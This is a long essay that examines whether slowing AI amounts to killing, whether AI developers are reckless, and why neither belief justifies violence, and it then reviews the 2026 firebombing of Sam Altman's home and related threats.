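Besides, both men in the bathtub story want the boy dead. Foot points out that philosophers on Rachels's side still accept that a person's reasons, and how hard it would have been to act differently, affect how guilty he is. A regulator who would be delighted to see every patient recover does not have the wish for someone's death that makes Jones so repellent.

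### Which defences work?

Supporters of a slowdown can reply that they were trying to save lives themselves, that AI might not have prevented the deaths, that nobody can name the victims, or that AI developers were endangering other people.

The chance that a rescue would have failed does not by itself excuse someone who prevents it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who puts small amounts of poison in her victim's meals, with a 20 percent chance that he will survive. If he dies, she has killed him. Likewise, a man who holds back a lifeguard can't excuse himself by saying that the lifeguard had only an even chance of arriving in time. But if the AI would never have found the cure, the delay caused no deaths, and with research nobody may ever know whether it would have. The less reason someone had to expect a cure, the less we can blame her for postponing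 it.

Not knowing who the victims will be is also a weak defense against the charge of murder. A terrorist whose bomb kills people in a railway station is a murderer even if he didn't know whom it would kill. But a slowdown, unlike a bomb, may also improve the chances of the people it harms. Suppose a pause lowers a healthy 20-year-old's chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than it raises her chance of dying of a disease. If she later dies of a disease she would have survived without the pause, the pause was still a good bet for her when it began. An 80-year-old with cancer has a stronger complaint, because the same pause may well have been a bad bet for him.

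The danger to others is a much better defence. Suppose a policeman stops Foot's jeep before it runs over the man stuck on the road, and the five people drown. The policeman has prevented aid, and he was right to do it. Foot similarly argues that nobody may knowingly expose a person to deadly fumes while making a substance that would save many, even if the poisoning is only a side effect. Fortune (2023) raised this objection in its reply to Andreessen, citing the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end".

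The word "theoretically" is important because in Foot's examples the person on the road or in the fumes is sure to die. An ambulance driving fast through a city also puts pedestrians at some risk, and a policeman who stopped it for that reason would be badly wrong. So this defence depends on how likely the catastrophe is. The person who imposes a slowdown may deserve no blame if the probability is high, but if it is negligible, she is in the same position as the policeman. The defence also doesn't cover a delay to narrow medical software, which carries no such danger, although Fortune doubted that anyone was seriously asking for such a delay.

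Good intentions alone don't rule out murder. A surgeon who kills a patient to give his organs to five others wants to save lives, but his plan requires the patient's death. A slowdown doesn't require anyone's death, because it would still achieve everything its supporters want if every patient waiting for a cure recovered by luck. "Murder" is therefore the wrong word, even if catastrophe is very unlikely and the slowdown is a terrible mistake. This argument doesn't rule out the word "killing", as the commander and the bridge show, and it doesn't excuse someone who ignored good evidence that the delay would do more harm than good.

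In another version of McMahan's net story, a firefighter moves the net from under one falling person to catch five others, and McMahan counts this as letting the one person die. Samuel Rickless goes further. He suspects that people call the enemy a killer largely because of his malice, and he argues that even a passer-by who moved the net to save the five would only be allowing a death. If Rickless is right, a government that delays cures to prevent a larger disaster may not be killing anyone, whoever owns the cures.

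### Murder in law

In English and American law, murder means unlawfully causing a death with a particular state of mind. An intention to kill is enough, so the man who held back the lifeguard because he wanted the swimmer to drown might well be charged with murder. An intention to cause serious injury is usually enough too, and many American states also accept extreme indifference to human life. Courts can treat knowledge that someone is practically certain to die much like intention. But an official who enforces a valid statute is not acting unlawfully, even if she knows that patients will die waiting. A transport minister who raises the speed limit on every motorway can also be practically certain that somebody will die, and she is not prosecuted for murder.

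American courts have considered a milder complaint against drug regulators. Abigail Burroughs could not get an experimental drug her oncologist had suggested, and she died of head and neck cancer in 2001, aged 21. Regulators approved the drug for her kind of cancer in 2006. Her father sued the Food and Drug Administration, and Flanigan describes how a three-judge appeal panel found in 2006 that terminally ill patients have a constitutional right to buy drugs that have passed the first phase of safety testing. The full court reheard the case and reversed the decision. Even the panel's ruling covered only drugs that already existed and had passed a safety test.

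The lethal-delay charge therefore still holds as an accusation of wrongly preventing aid. Anyone who stops others from offering a life-saving technology owes the people who would have used it a good reason, and a better one if the technology is proven and its risks are small. An official who blocked a tested medical AI only to protect his own career would have no such reason, and Flanigan's "wrongfully kill" might be a fair description of what he did. The charge has very little force against a company that delays its own model.

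### Are AI developers attempting to murder everyone?

Stop AI reportedly accused OpenAI of attempting to murder every living thing. This accusation has a better basis than Andreessen's in one respect, because developers whose AI wiped out humanity would have started the events that killed everyone, while regulators who delay a cure leave people exposed to an existing disease. People also can't opt out of the risk from AI, which is why Häggström complains about the lack of consent.

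One complication is that the AI might act on its own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fiona Woollard argues that the extent to which a machine's designers count as doing harm through it depends partly on norms that people haven't established yet. The AI's independence is unlikely to clear its developers completely, just as a man who lets a tiger loose in a crowd is still partly to blame for the harm it does.

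Saying that somebody else would have built the same system also doesn't help a developer much. The philosopher Frances Howard-Snyder imagines an assassin who shoots his victim while a second assassin stands ready to fire if he hesitates. The victim would have died in any case, but the first assassin still killed him. A developer has a better reply if it can show that the system would be more dangerous in a competitor's hands, but then it needs evidence that it is more careful than the competitor.

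The accusation of attempted murder against AI developers fails because they don't intend to kill anyone. Attempting murder means trying to kill, so even extreme indifference to deaths generally isn't enough. The developers' plans to cure diseases and sell software depend on people staying alive. The same test of intent clears the regulator of murder, so someone who accepts it there can't very well reject it for developers.

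Jacob Coxon accused his former employers of recklessness, which is a more accurate charge. To be reckless, a developer must know about the risk and lack a good enough reason for taking it. Developers who have themselves warned that AI could kill everyone can hardly claim not to know about the risk. A developer who sincerely believes there is no danger may be negligent but isn't reckless. Whether the risk is justified depends on how large it is, how much good the AI would do, and how much safer the AI would become if developers waited.

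If a reckless launch killed people and courts still functioned, an American prosecutor might be able to argue that it was murder through extreme indifference to human life. Until someone dies, the wrong is endangering people.

### Imposed risks and withheld benefits

The difference between imposing a risk and withholding a benefit also affects how much danger would justify a delay. If every death counts the same, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the catastrophe probability by more than 0.75 percentage points. Now suppose a death that developers impose counts k times as much as a death that faster development would have prevented. The threshold becomes

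0.75 / k percentage points

If k is 5, a year's delay is justified when it lowers the risk by 0.15 percentage points. Foot's fumes example suggests that k should be well above 1 when a death is certain, since she would forbid the factory even though its product would save many people. But an infinite k would be absurd for small risks, because it would forbid anyone to drive an ambulance.

Accelerationists can argue for a k close to 1 because many of the people AI endangers are also people it might cure, whereas the man on the road gains nothing when the jeep runs over him. A dangerous launch would then be more like Bostrom's heart operation than like killing one man to save others. But a k of exactly 1 is hard to accept, because people haven't consented to the risk and a launch would endanger young people who would do better to wait, though no argument here leads to a particular number. People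 also disagree by far more than a factor of five about how much a year of safety research would reduce the danger, so for most of them the choice of k won't determine whether they favor delay.

Quinn adds that a wrong that is harder to justify isn't always more blameworthy when committed without justification. He writes that blame depends much more on "motive and expected harm", in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. So developers need a stronger justification for endangering people than regulators need for delaying a cure, but that doesn't make every developer worse than every regulator. A developer who takes a tiny risk after careful tests may deserve less blame than an official who keeps a proven treatment from thousands of patients for no good reason. The same developer would deserve far more blame if he privately thought there was a one in ten chance of killing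 everyone and launched to beat a competitor by a month.

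## Would either belief justify violence if it were true?

Critics of AI safety advocates argue that anyone who believes developers are taking a serious chance of killing everyone should be willing to use force against them. They make this argument to discredit the belief, not to recommend violence. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a newsletter article published in the days after someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in April 2026, asks why people who expect extinction would stop at op-eds and conference speeches. It claims that most safety advocates are utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, so the larger the harm they fear, the more extreme the response they must accept. Once petitions have failed, it says, they have "no logical ceiling on justified action". The article grants that PauseAI and Stop AI seemed sincere when they condemned the attack, but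 says that condemning it doesn't change what their beliefs imply.

Other people conclude from the same argument that safety advocates are insincere. In *Terrorism is bad actually*, the blogger nablatheta complains about critics who suggest that safety advocates should be bombing data centres and can't be serious if they aren't. Someone could also conclude that the belief must be false. The LessWrong post *Taking political violence seriously* describes a friend of the writer who insisted that nobody could ever build superintelligence. He said that if he thought anyone could, he would want to kill everyone working on it.

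The friend's reasoning is bad, because what a belief would make someone do has no bearing on whether it is true. People are right to be wary of ideas that push them towards drastic acts, but that is a reason to check the ideas more carefully.

The other two conclusions depend on premises that critics usually leave out. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI will probably kill everyone unless somebody stops it.
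2. Anything that would stop it is justified.
3. Violence would stop it.
4. So violence is justified.

Someone who accepts the first premise may stay peaceful because she rejects the second, the third or both. Only if she accepts all three does staying peaceful show that she is insincere, and hardly any safety advocates accept all three.

### The same argument against people who slow AI

A similar argument for violence can start from the lethal-delay charge. If AI would eventually prevent 15 million deaths a year, each day of delay leads to about 41,000 deaths. If the people who cause the delay are murderers, they are carrying out a massacre every day, and most people think it is right to use force to stop a massacre.

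A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum where many safety advocates write, compared the two arguments and rejected both. The contributor wrote that one could call building unsafe AGI a kind of violence, and could equally say that everyone who delays AGI is committing violence that justifies violence in return. The contributor did not want to live in a world where people reason like that, and defended a rule against killing that allows private individuals no exceptions. People who imagine using a little violence tend to assume that nobody will retaliate, but their opponents would probably do so and stop listening to arguments.

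Andreessen charged that slowing AI amounts to murder, but he proposed to win his opponents over, not to use violence against them. If staying peaceful proved that safety advocates don't believe what they say, it would prove the same about him.

### The conditions on defensive force

Harming someone in order to stop a threat to oneself or others is called defensive force. Philosophers and lawyers usually allow it only under certain conditions, most of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) explains:

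- **A liable target.** The person harmed must lack the usual right not to be harmed. A man who tries to kill a rival out of jealousy has no complaint if the rival kills him first.
- **Necessity.** The defender must not have a less harmful option that is about as likely to work.
- **A real chance of success.** Harm that can't stop the threat isn't necessary for stopping it.
- **Proportion.** The harm must not be excessive for the good it does. Nobody may use a flamethrower to prevent a slap.
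- **Imminence.** The attack must be about to happen. This condition comes mainly from the law, which *Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) summarises as requiring a reasonable belief that force is necessary against an "imminent and unlawful attack".

People sometimes justify harming someone who isn't liable by saying it is the lesser evil, as when an engineer diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. This justification requires the good to be much larger than the harm, and the harm must still be necessary.

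The table assumes that each belief is true and asks whether private violence would meet the conditions.

| Condition | AI will probably kill everyone | Delaying AI is killing people |
|---|---|---|
| Liable target | Possibly some developers, if they knowingly take an unjustified risk | Possibly an official who knowingly blocks a proven treatment for no good reason, though perhaps not liable to be killed |
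| Necessity | Not met while laws, treaties and persuasion are available | Not met while courts, elections and lobbying are available |
| Chance of success | Not met, because other people would continue the work | Not met, because other officials would take over and somebody would still have to find the cures |
| Proportion | Met, if violence would work | Met, if violence would work |
| Imminence | Not met while the catastrophe is years away | Met only where somebody is withholding a treatment that already works |

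### Who could be liable?

Some philosophers think only blameworthy people are liable to defensive harm. Others, including Jeff McMahan, think moral responsibility for a threat to an innocent person is enough. McMahan gives the example of a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and will hit a pedestrian. He thinks the pedestrian may kill the driver if there is no other escape, because the driver knew that driving carries some risk. Many philosophers disagree. A developer who thinks his AI is safe resembles this driver. The case for liability is far stronger if he expects the AI to kill everyone and builds it anyway, so safety advocates can't rule out that some developers would be liable if the warnings are true.

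But an attacker can be wrong about the threat. In another of McMahan's cases, a homeowner hears that a murderer has escaped from prison. The murderer's innocent twin, whose car has broken down, rings her doorbell, and she takes aim at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but on McMahan's view the twin may kill her to save himself, because she is threatening an innocent person. Someone who attacks a developer because of a mistaken forecast, or a regulator because of a mistaken death count, would be in the homeowner's position.

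Regulators are harder to treat as liable than developers, because the patients die of disease. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which Amanda attacks Valerie as Valerie is about to save Billy's life. The attack would only break Valerie's finger, but it would stop her from saving Billy. Valerie is probably permitted to use more force than a broken finger alone would justify. Whether she may kill Amanda depends on whether people who prevent a rescue are liable to as much harm as people who kill. Unlike Amanda, a regulator who delays a model isn't attacking anyone.

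If the slowdown is justified, McMahan would go further: the regulator isn't liable at all, even though patients die because of it. He holds that a good enough justification removes liability, which is why he thinks nobody may kill the engineer who diverts the trolley. A company that merely slows its own research has an even stronger claim not to be attacked. At worst it resembles a woman who lets a man drown to keep her shoes dry. Some philosophers think the man may save himself even if she loses a finger as a result, but killing her would be a far greater harm.

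If either belief were true, many people besides those who make the decisions would also share the blame. Investors and chipmakers help to build AI, and donors and petitioners help to delay it. Philosophers disagree about how liable such helpers are. Someone who poisons arrows for an archer seems about as liable as the archer, but it is hard to believe that everyone who pays for a chatbot or signs a petition is liable, because that would make millions of people legitimate targets.

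Calling someone a murderer implies that the first condition has been met. Zvi Mowshowitz writes a newsletter on AI and thinks that AI may well kill everyone. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, he asks people who warn about AI to stop calling anyone a murderer or evil, even if they think the words are accurate. His advice would apply equally to Andreessen.

### What large stakes justify

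The number of lives at stake matters most for proportion. If an attack would save 8 billion people, it is hard to imagine an injury to a guilty attacker that would be excessive. In that sense, The Dossier is right that there is no upper limit. But proportion is only one of the conditions, and high stakes don't make the others easier to meet.

Large stakes can even make violence worse. Suppose N people would die in a catastrophe. An attack lowers the probability of catastrophe by a, perhaps by disrupting one company, and raises it by b, perhaps by making the remaining companies more reckless. The average number of lives saved is

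N × (a − b)

If b is larger than a, the result is negative, and it becomes more negative as N grows. For example, if 8 billion lives were at stake, an attack that lowered the risk by a hypothetical 0.01 percentage points in some ways and raised it by 0.05 in others would cause 3.2 million more deaths on average. So someone who cares only about results, and thinks the stakes are enormous, also has an enormous reason not to make things worse.

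Yudkowsky argues in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that the benefit of violence would be close to zero. A company would replace an executive who disappeared, and if a researcher died, somebody else would make the same discovery a few months later. In his view, a superintelligence built in another country would be just as deadly, so preventing 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

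This is a little too quick, because his own side wants delay, and in Gan's model even a few months can greatly reduce the danger. But a pause helps in that model only if the company moves its computers to safety research. An attack wouldn't make the company do that, and might lead it to spend more on guards and less on safety.

*Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* gives many reasons to expect a large b. Frightened executives might hurry to finish. Companies might cancel outside audits on security grounds, and employees who raised concerns might come under suspicion. China's government would probably refuse to deal with a movement that it associated with terrorism, which would make a treaty harder to reach. These are plausible guesses. One reader objected that people who favour violence are unlikely to argue back in public, so errors in such lists tend to go uncorrected. The post's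 writer had asked two AI systems to look for mistakes, but left out the best case for the other side, fearing that someone would quote it out of context.

*Taking political violence seriously* argues that larger campaigns of violence would fail too, because thousands of people would have to agree to mass murder and keep it secret. It argues that this would be harder to arrange than a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

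The second argument doesn't justify violence either. If somebody attacked a regulator, the law would remain in force and another official would enforce it. The public would probably become more sympathetic to regulation, and the delay might get longer. Even if the attack frightened a government into giving up the slowdown, researchers would still have to find and test the drugs before anybody was cured.

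A person who has lost all hope might reply that violence can be justified even if it can't succeed. Daniel Statman gives the example of a man surrounded by killers who has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them but not to save himself. Most people think he may shoot, and some philosophers explain this by saying that he defends his honour or protests against the wrong. But his attackers are certainly trying to kill him, and his shots don't put anyone else in greater danger. Neither is true of an attack on an AI developer or a regulator, which might also injure relatives or neighbours. McMahan argues in *The Limits of Self-Defense* that a victim should break an attacker's arm rather than injure an innocent bystander less severely, because only the attacker is liable to be harmed.

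### How the two beliefs differ

Although both arguments fail, they may not be equally tempting. Someone who hears that AI will kill everyone hears that it will kill his children, and he can probably name a few of the people building it, such as Altman and Amodei. The people accused of lethal delay are a much larger and vaguer group of campaigners, legislators and officials, most of whom he has never heard of. Most of the alleged victims are also strangers to him, and they die of diseases that nobody gave them on purpose. A listener with a dying child may take the charge just as personally, but fewer people are in that position at any one time.

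This difference also has some moral importance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think people may give extra weight to their own and their families' lives, and so may do things in self-defence that an outsider may not do for them. On that view, doom rhetoric would give every listener a slightly better excuse for violence than the charge gives a healthy listener. But these philosophers don't think a person may kill whoever he likes to save his family, and giving his family's lives extra weight doesn't make a useless attack effective.

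One can argue that the charge is the more dangerous of the two beliefs, because people are indisputably dying of diseases such as cancer now, whereas the AI catastrophe is only a forecast. Someone who expects the catastrophe has to wait, perhaps for years, before the danger is imminent, and may change their mind in the meantime.

But a slowdown that begins today doesn't cause today's deaths. Most of the cures Andreessen hopes for are years away, so the charge is mostly about future deaths too. The objection is correct about technology that already works. If a government banned a driverless car that had proved safer than human drivers, people would soon die in crashes the car would have avoided. That would be closer to an imminent threat than anything a frontier model has done so far.

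Even if the charge were true, violence would be neither necessary nor likely to succeed. Abigail Burroughs's father had one of the most sympathetic cases against the FDA that critics of drug regulation have ever had, yet hardly anyone would say that losing in court entitled him to attack the officials.

In one way, the catastrophe is the more urgent of the two, because a patient group that loses a lawsuit this year can still save next year's patients, while extinction can't be reversed. *Self-Defense Without Imminence* argues that the law should drop the imminence requirement because it can forbid a person to act at the only time when force would save him. Somebody who fears extinction could use that argument to say he needn't wait until the AI is ready. But the argument applies only if force is necessary, so it doesn't justify force if a law would work better. Larry Alexander (2011), in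 *Self-Defense*, points out that all self-defence happens before the attack it is meant to prevent, yet almost nobody who writes about it says how probable the attack has to be. This gap is important for AI because estimates of the probability of catastrophe run from almost zero to almost certain.

### Law and private violence

Yudkowsky wants to use force to stop superintelligence, but only through law. His main point in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is that lawful force is predictable and avoidable. It comes from a short list of known sources, such as the city and the state, and people can stay safe by learning and following the rules. He admits that laws can be terribly unjust. But a taxpayer who pays what he owes knows nobody will shoot him over his taxes, while the victim of a private attack may have had no warning and no way to avoid it.

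Yudkowsky's proposed treaty would gather the specialised chips used for advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country refused to comply, the others would try diplomacy first and, as a last resort, destroy its illegal data centre with conventional weapons. He made a similar proposal in Time magazine in 2023, and critics have called it incitement ever since. Liron Shapira, who debated the point with a critic in 2026, replies that a strictly enforced treaty isn't a call for violence, because violence follows only if somebody breaks it. This plays down the threat, since an airstrike could kill people who had no say in their government's decision, and a nuclear-armed country might retaliate. Yudkowsky is more candid, and says it would be beneath him to pretend that he isn't calling on force.

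His comparison with nuclear weapons explains why he thinks only states can do this. In 1945, many people feared that if every country had the bomb, somebody would eventually use it. They worked for international controls rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines, since other mines would have supplied the metal. The United States and the Soviet Union both came to support these controls, which greatly slowed the spread of the weapons. Some readers replied that it took Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis to persuade governments, and that AI might not give a survivable warning. If so, peaceful efforts may fail, but that doesn't make violence more likely to work.

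Another reader objected that the state isn't always on the side of the law. When the English Parliament fought Charles I, it claimed legitimacy on the grounds that the king was breaking the rules. Yudkowsky's distinction is weakest in cases like that, where a government has closed off every peaceful way to oppose it. Safety advocates are in a very different position, now that Amodei and many employees of AI companies have publicly asked the American government to help control the pace of AI development.

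Accelerationists can use the same distinction. A law that slows AI is lawful force. A company can avoid punishment by obeying it, and can challenge it in court or help elect politicians who will repeal it. Opponents of drug regulation won faster reviews for some medicines by political means. If accelerationists think a moratorium would lead to millions of deaths, they have a strong reason to campaign against it.

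### Is "it wouldn't work" a moral reason?

Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about why private violence would fail. He writes that there is no need for a "weird upsetting conversation" about committing terrible acts to save the world, because such acts wouldn't save it. He imagines a parent whose child has cancer. Killing puppies won't cure the child, however certain the diagnosis is or however desperate the parent feels.

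Critics reply that rejecting terrorism only because it would backfire isn't a moral refusal, since someone who does so might accept terrorism if the facts changed. According to a reader, when people asked Yudkowsky on Twitter whether he would support terrorism that worked, he replied that he had never said he would, and linked to his earlier essay arguing that among humans the ends don't justify the means.

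Zvi calls this perhaps the worst argument of all. He says political violence would be immoral even if it were effective. People stress that it doesn't work, he explains, because that is less obvious, and nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. He thinks it is crazy to treat someone as a would-be terrorist for giving one good reason against violence and not another. He is right, because saying that violence doesn't work doesn't imply that you would support it if it did.

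*Taking political violence seriously* criticises both men on different grounds. Its writer thinks Zvi's "never" won't persuade someone tempted by violence and isn't strictly true, because laws also rest on force. The second point is a little unfair, since Zvi makes an exception for law enforcement. The writer also finds the puppies a poor analogy, because killing a researcher is at least more likely to slow AI than killing a puppy is to cure cancer. Because the post is addressed to people who think the stakes outweigh morality, it relies almost entirely on practical arguments and mentions in a footnote that violence is also immoral.

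Yudkowsky makes the practical argument that nonviolent movements succeed more often. Another safety advocate who cites the same kind of research admits that it mostly covers campaigns for independence or a change of regime, which are very different from a campaign for a law on AI. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* cited a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues of experiments in which people read news articles about protests. Nonviolent protests raised support for the cause by a quarter of a standard deviation. Violent protests didn't raise support, but they lowered it by only 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Someone else objected that such studies can't measure whether violence works by frightening people.

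Given this evidence, it would be unwise to object to violence only on the ground that it doesn't work. *Taking political violence seriously* even says there is a case for pressing an imaginary button that would pause AI indefinitely and kill millions of people. A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million deaths on average, so the case is easy to make on numbers alone. The Dossier's worry is therefore reasonable when applied to anyone who judges actions only by their results and trusts their own estimates.

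Many people who judge actions by their results also accept firm rules. In *What Deontological Bars?*, Scott Alexander argues that nobody should assassinate an elected leader, even one whose bad policies may kill thousands. Any leader will have at least one armed opponent who thinks the policies are that bad. Without a rule against assassination, every leader would face constant assassination attempts, and the country would fall apart or turn into a security state. The same reasoning rules out attacks on regulators by people who believe that slowing AI kills people, and attacks on developers by people who expect AI to cause extinction. People can apply it without first settling which belief is true.

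A believer may answer that his case is an exception because the threat is real. In a LessWrong discussion called *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?*, one contributor replied that almost everyone who claims such an exception is mistaken and ends up doing harm. A few might be right, but they would feel no more certain than the others, so a rule that exempted people who feel certain wouldn't protect anyone.

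## What threats and attacks has each side faced?

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, tried to kill Sam Altman with a firebomb on 10 April 2026. When police arrested him, he was carrying a document about "our impending extinction".

People who criticise AI or want to regulate it have also faced hostility, but much of it has been of a different kind, so this section distinguishes four kinds of event. A physical attack injures people or damages property, or is an attempt to do so. A threat announces an attack. Harassment frightens or wears down its target without an attack or a threat. Legal and political pressure, such as a subpoena or an election campaign, is lawful, though it can be very unwelcome.

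### The firebombing of Sam Altman's home

The most detailed account is an affidavit that an FBI agent swore three days later to obtain an arrest warrant, so it gives only the prosecution's side. According to Villalobos (2026), in *Criminal Complaint*, at about 3.37 a.m. Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there and found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a lighter. Cameras recorded both scenes, and nobody was hurt. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) reported almost four weeks later that officials still hadn't said whether Altman was at home.

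The document had three parts. In the first, "Your Last Warning", Moreno-Gama gave his name, wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of people who appeared to be AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about the danger of extinction. In the third, a letter to Altman in case he survived, Moreno-Gama told him to take his survival as a divine sign and redeem himself. Moreno-Gama apparently emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the same day.

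This makes Moreno-Gama's stated motive unusually clear. He also wrote that if he was "going to advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example and show that he was sincere. Critics of safety advocates use a similar test when they ask why people who expect extinction don't turn to force. But Moreno-Gama applied it to his own call for killings, and PauseAI and Stop AI have never called for killings.

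He faces federal and state charges. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The "firearm" can be the firebomb, because the federal statute counts incendiary devices as firearms. California prosecutors have brought eight more charges, including two counts of attempted murder. *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), an AP report published by Newsmax, reports that the alleged victims are Altman and a security guard at his home, and that the state charges carry between 19 years and life.

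The same article quotes the federal prosecutor Craig Missakian as saying, "We will treat this as an act of domestic terrorism," but the quotation omits a condition. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he said prosecutors would do so if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama wanted to change public policy or coerce officials. Neither of the federal charges is a terrorism charge.

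Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was having a mental-health crisis and didn't want to harm anyone. She calls the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026).

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* describes a bail hearing later in May, where the defence and prosecution set out more of their evidence. Ward said that until his health declined, her client had been an ordinary community-college student with a pizzeria job and no criminal record. He had started seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that he had spent weeks planning to rent a car, get a gun and ammunition, drive to California and buy kerosene. She said he had wanted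 to kill the people in the house, or flush them out and kill them as they left. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of the doctor's report it gave her.

Judge Kenneth Wine refused to release Moreno-Gama. Wine accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill, but said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently".

The two accounts of his state of mind conflict less than the lawyers suggest. A person with psychosis can plan for weeks, and the content of their fears can come from what healthy people have told them. His illness doesn't change what he wrote, though it may greatly affect how much blame he deserves.

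A second person may also have been involved. In June, Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, relayed a San Francisco Chronicle report that police were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout on his behalf. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since she may have known nothing about his plans.

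On 8 July, the court heard that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which allows some defendants to get treatment instead of a trial. Ward said the defence wasn't asking for it at that point. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that she now described his condition on the night as acute psychosis, and that the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The allegations about his plans and intentions were still unproven in July.

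### What he had to do with PauseAI and Stop AI

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack. Anyone can join the forum, and PauseAI says he had no role in the group. By its count, he posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though PauseAI said that one had been flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI has an interest in making the connection look slight, but investigators can presumably check the messages. Discord banned him after the attack for "off-platform behavior", which suggests that it banned him for the attack rather than for anything he had posted.

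He was less involved with Stop AI. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that he asked on the group's forum earlier in 2026, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him it would.

He was less guarded in an online exchange with the hosts of *The Last Invention*, a podcast about AI, where he talked about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of a health insurer in 2024. He also told the podcast's reporters in an interview before the attack that AI would probably end the human race, according to Abrams (2026) in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*. Yet he had also publicly supported peaceful measures against the dangers of AI, Ward says.

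He spent time among safety advocates and shared their main fear. These accounts contain no evidence that either group encouraged him to attack anyone, and Stop AI's only reported exchange with him about violence was a warning. People have nonetheless argued fiercely about whether the groups' public warnings are to blame.

### Attacks with other motives

Two other shootings made the news in the same week, and both can easily end up in a list of attacks inspired by fear of AI.

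In the first attack, somebody fired 13 shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis city councilman, and left a note that read "No Data Centers". Gibson had supported a data centre in his district. His eight-year-old son was at home, but neither of them was hurt. The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads* dates the attack to 6 April, while other reports put it a day later, perhaps because it happened in the middle of the night. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* (2026) says police had not arrested anyone when it was published.

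This attack endangered a family much more than the one in San Francisco did, and the note makes it clearly political. But there is nothing in the note about extinction. People oppose data centres because of noise, water, land and electricity bills, and would do so even if nobody had heard of superintelligence. A count of threats to officials could also easily include Gibson among the regulators because he is a legislator, although his attacker's complaint was that he had helped the industry.

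The second shooting took place outside Altman's house early on Sunday 12 April, two days after the firebombing, when somebody fired a shot from a moving car. The Advocate's *Texas suspect charged in firebombing* reports that police recovered several firearms and arrested two people on suspicion of negligent discharge, or firing a gun carelessly. OpenAI told Fox News that the shooting had no connection with Altman and that there was no sign anyone had targeted his home. This denial is fairly convincing, because OpenAI would have had good reason to speak up if it believed somebody had shot at its chief executive. Zvi, who was writing about political violence at the time, declined to comment on the incident until more was known.

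Harassment over data centres had started earlier. The Verge cites a database from Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative that lists a handful of cases of threats and harassment against local officials. In one 2025 case, masked protesters went to the home of a utility board member in Ypsilanti, Michigan, to object to a planned computing centre, and one allegedly smashed a printer on the lawn. People have also vandalised robotaxis and delivery robots, and in 2025 some attacked Tesla cars and showrooms because of Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration.

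The Straits Times groups the April attacks as signs of dread and resentment about AI, but also says they have no demonstrable ties to one another. Of the three incidents that week, only the firebombing has a known link to fear of extinction, so counting all three as results of doom rhetoric triples the known number.

### Threats against AI companies and against a critic

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices for an afternoon after hearing that a man formerly associated with Stop AI had threatened to hurt its employees. No attack took place that day. Stop AI had already broken with him and said it was committed to non-violence. After the firebombing five months later, the group said its co-founders had been removed for making "provocative statements regarding violence" in 2025. That can't mean all of them, because The Straits Times quotes Valerie Sizemore, whom it calls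 a co-founder, speaking for the group in April 2026.

We can learn more about the safety movement from this case than from the firebombing, because the man had belonged to an activist group and not just posted on its forum. The case also shows the group acting against people who talked about violence. But a reported threat is weaker evidence than a fire caught on camera, and the public knows much less about what he said and meant to do.

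Reports of threats to staff at Anthropic and OpenAI followed in July 2026. A threat to an AI company isn't by itself evidence about doom rhetoric, because people have many other reasons to hate these companies. The New Republic cites a March 2026 Gallup survey that found 31 percent of Generation Z felt angry about AI, up from 22 percent. Most of them were probably thinking about jobs or school. A threat should be grouped with the Altman case only if the person who made it feared that AI would kill everyone.

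On the other side, Gary Marcus wrote in April 2026, "One investor today called for violence against me." Zvi quoted the post as evidence that calls for violence don't come only from people who worry about AI. In the part Zvi quoted, Marcus doesn't name the investor or repeat what he said, but adds that another investor had lied about him and that such people were "feeling the heat".

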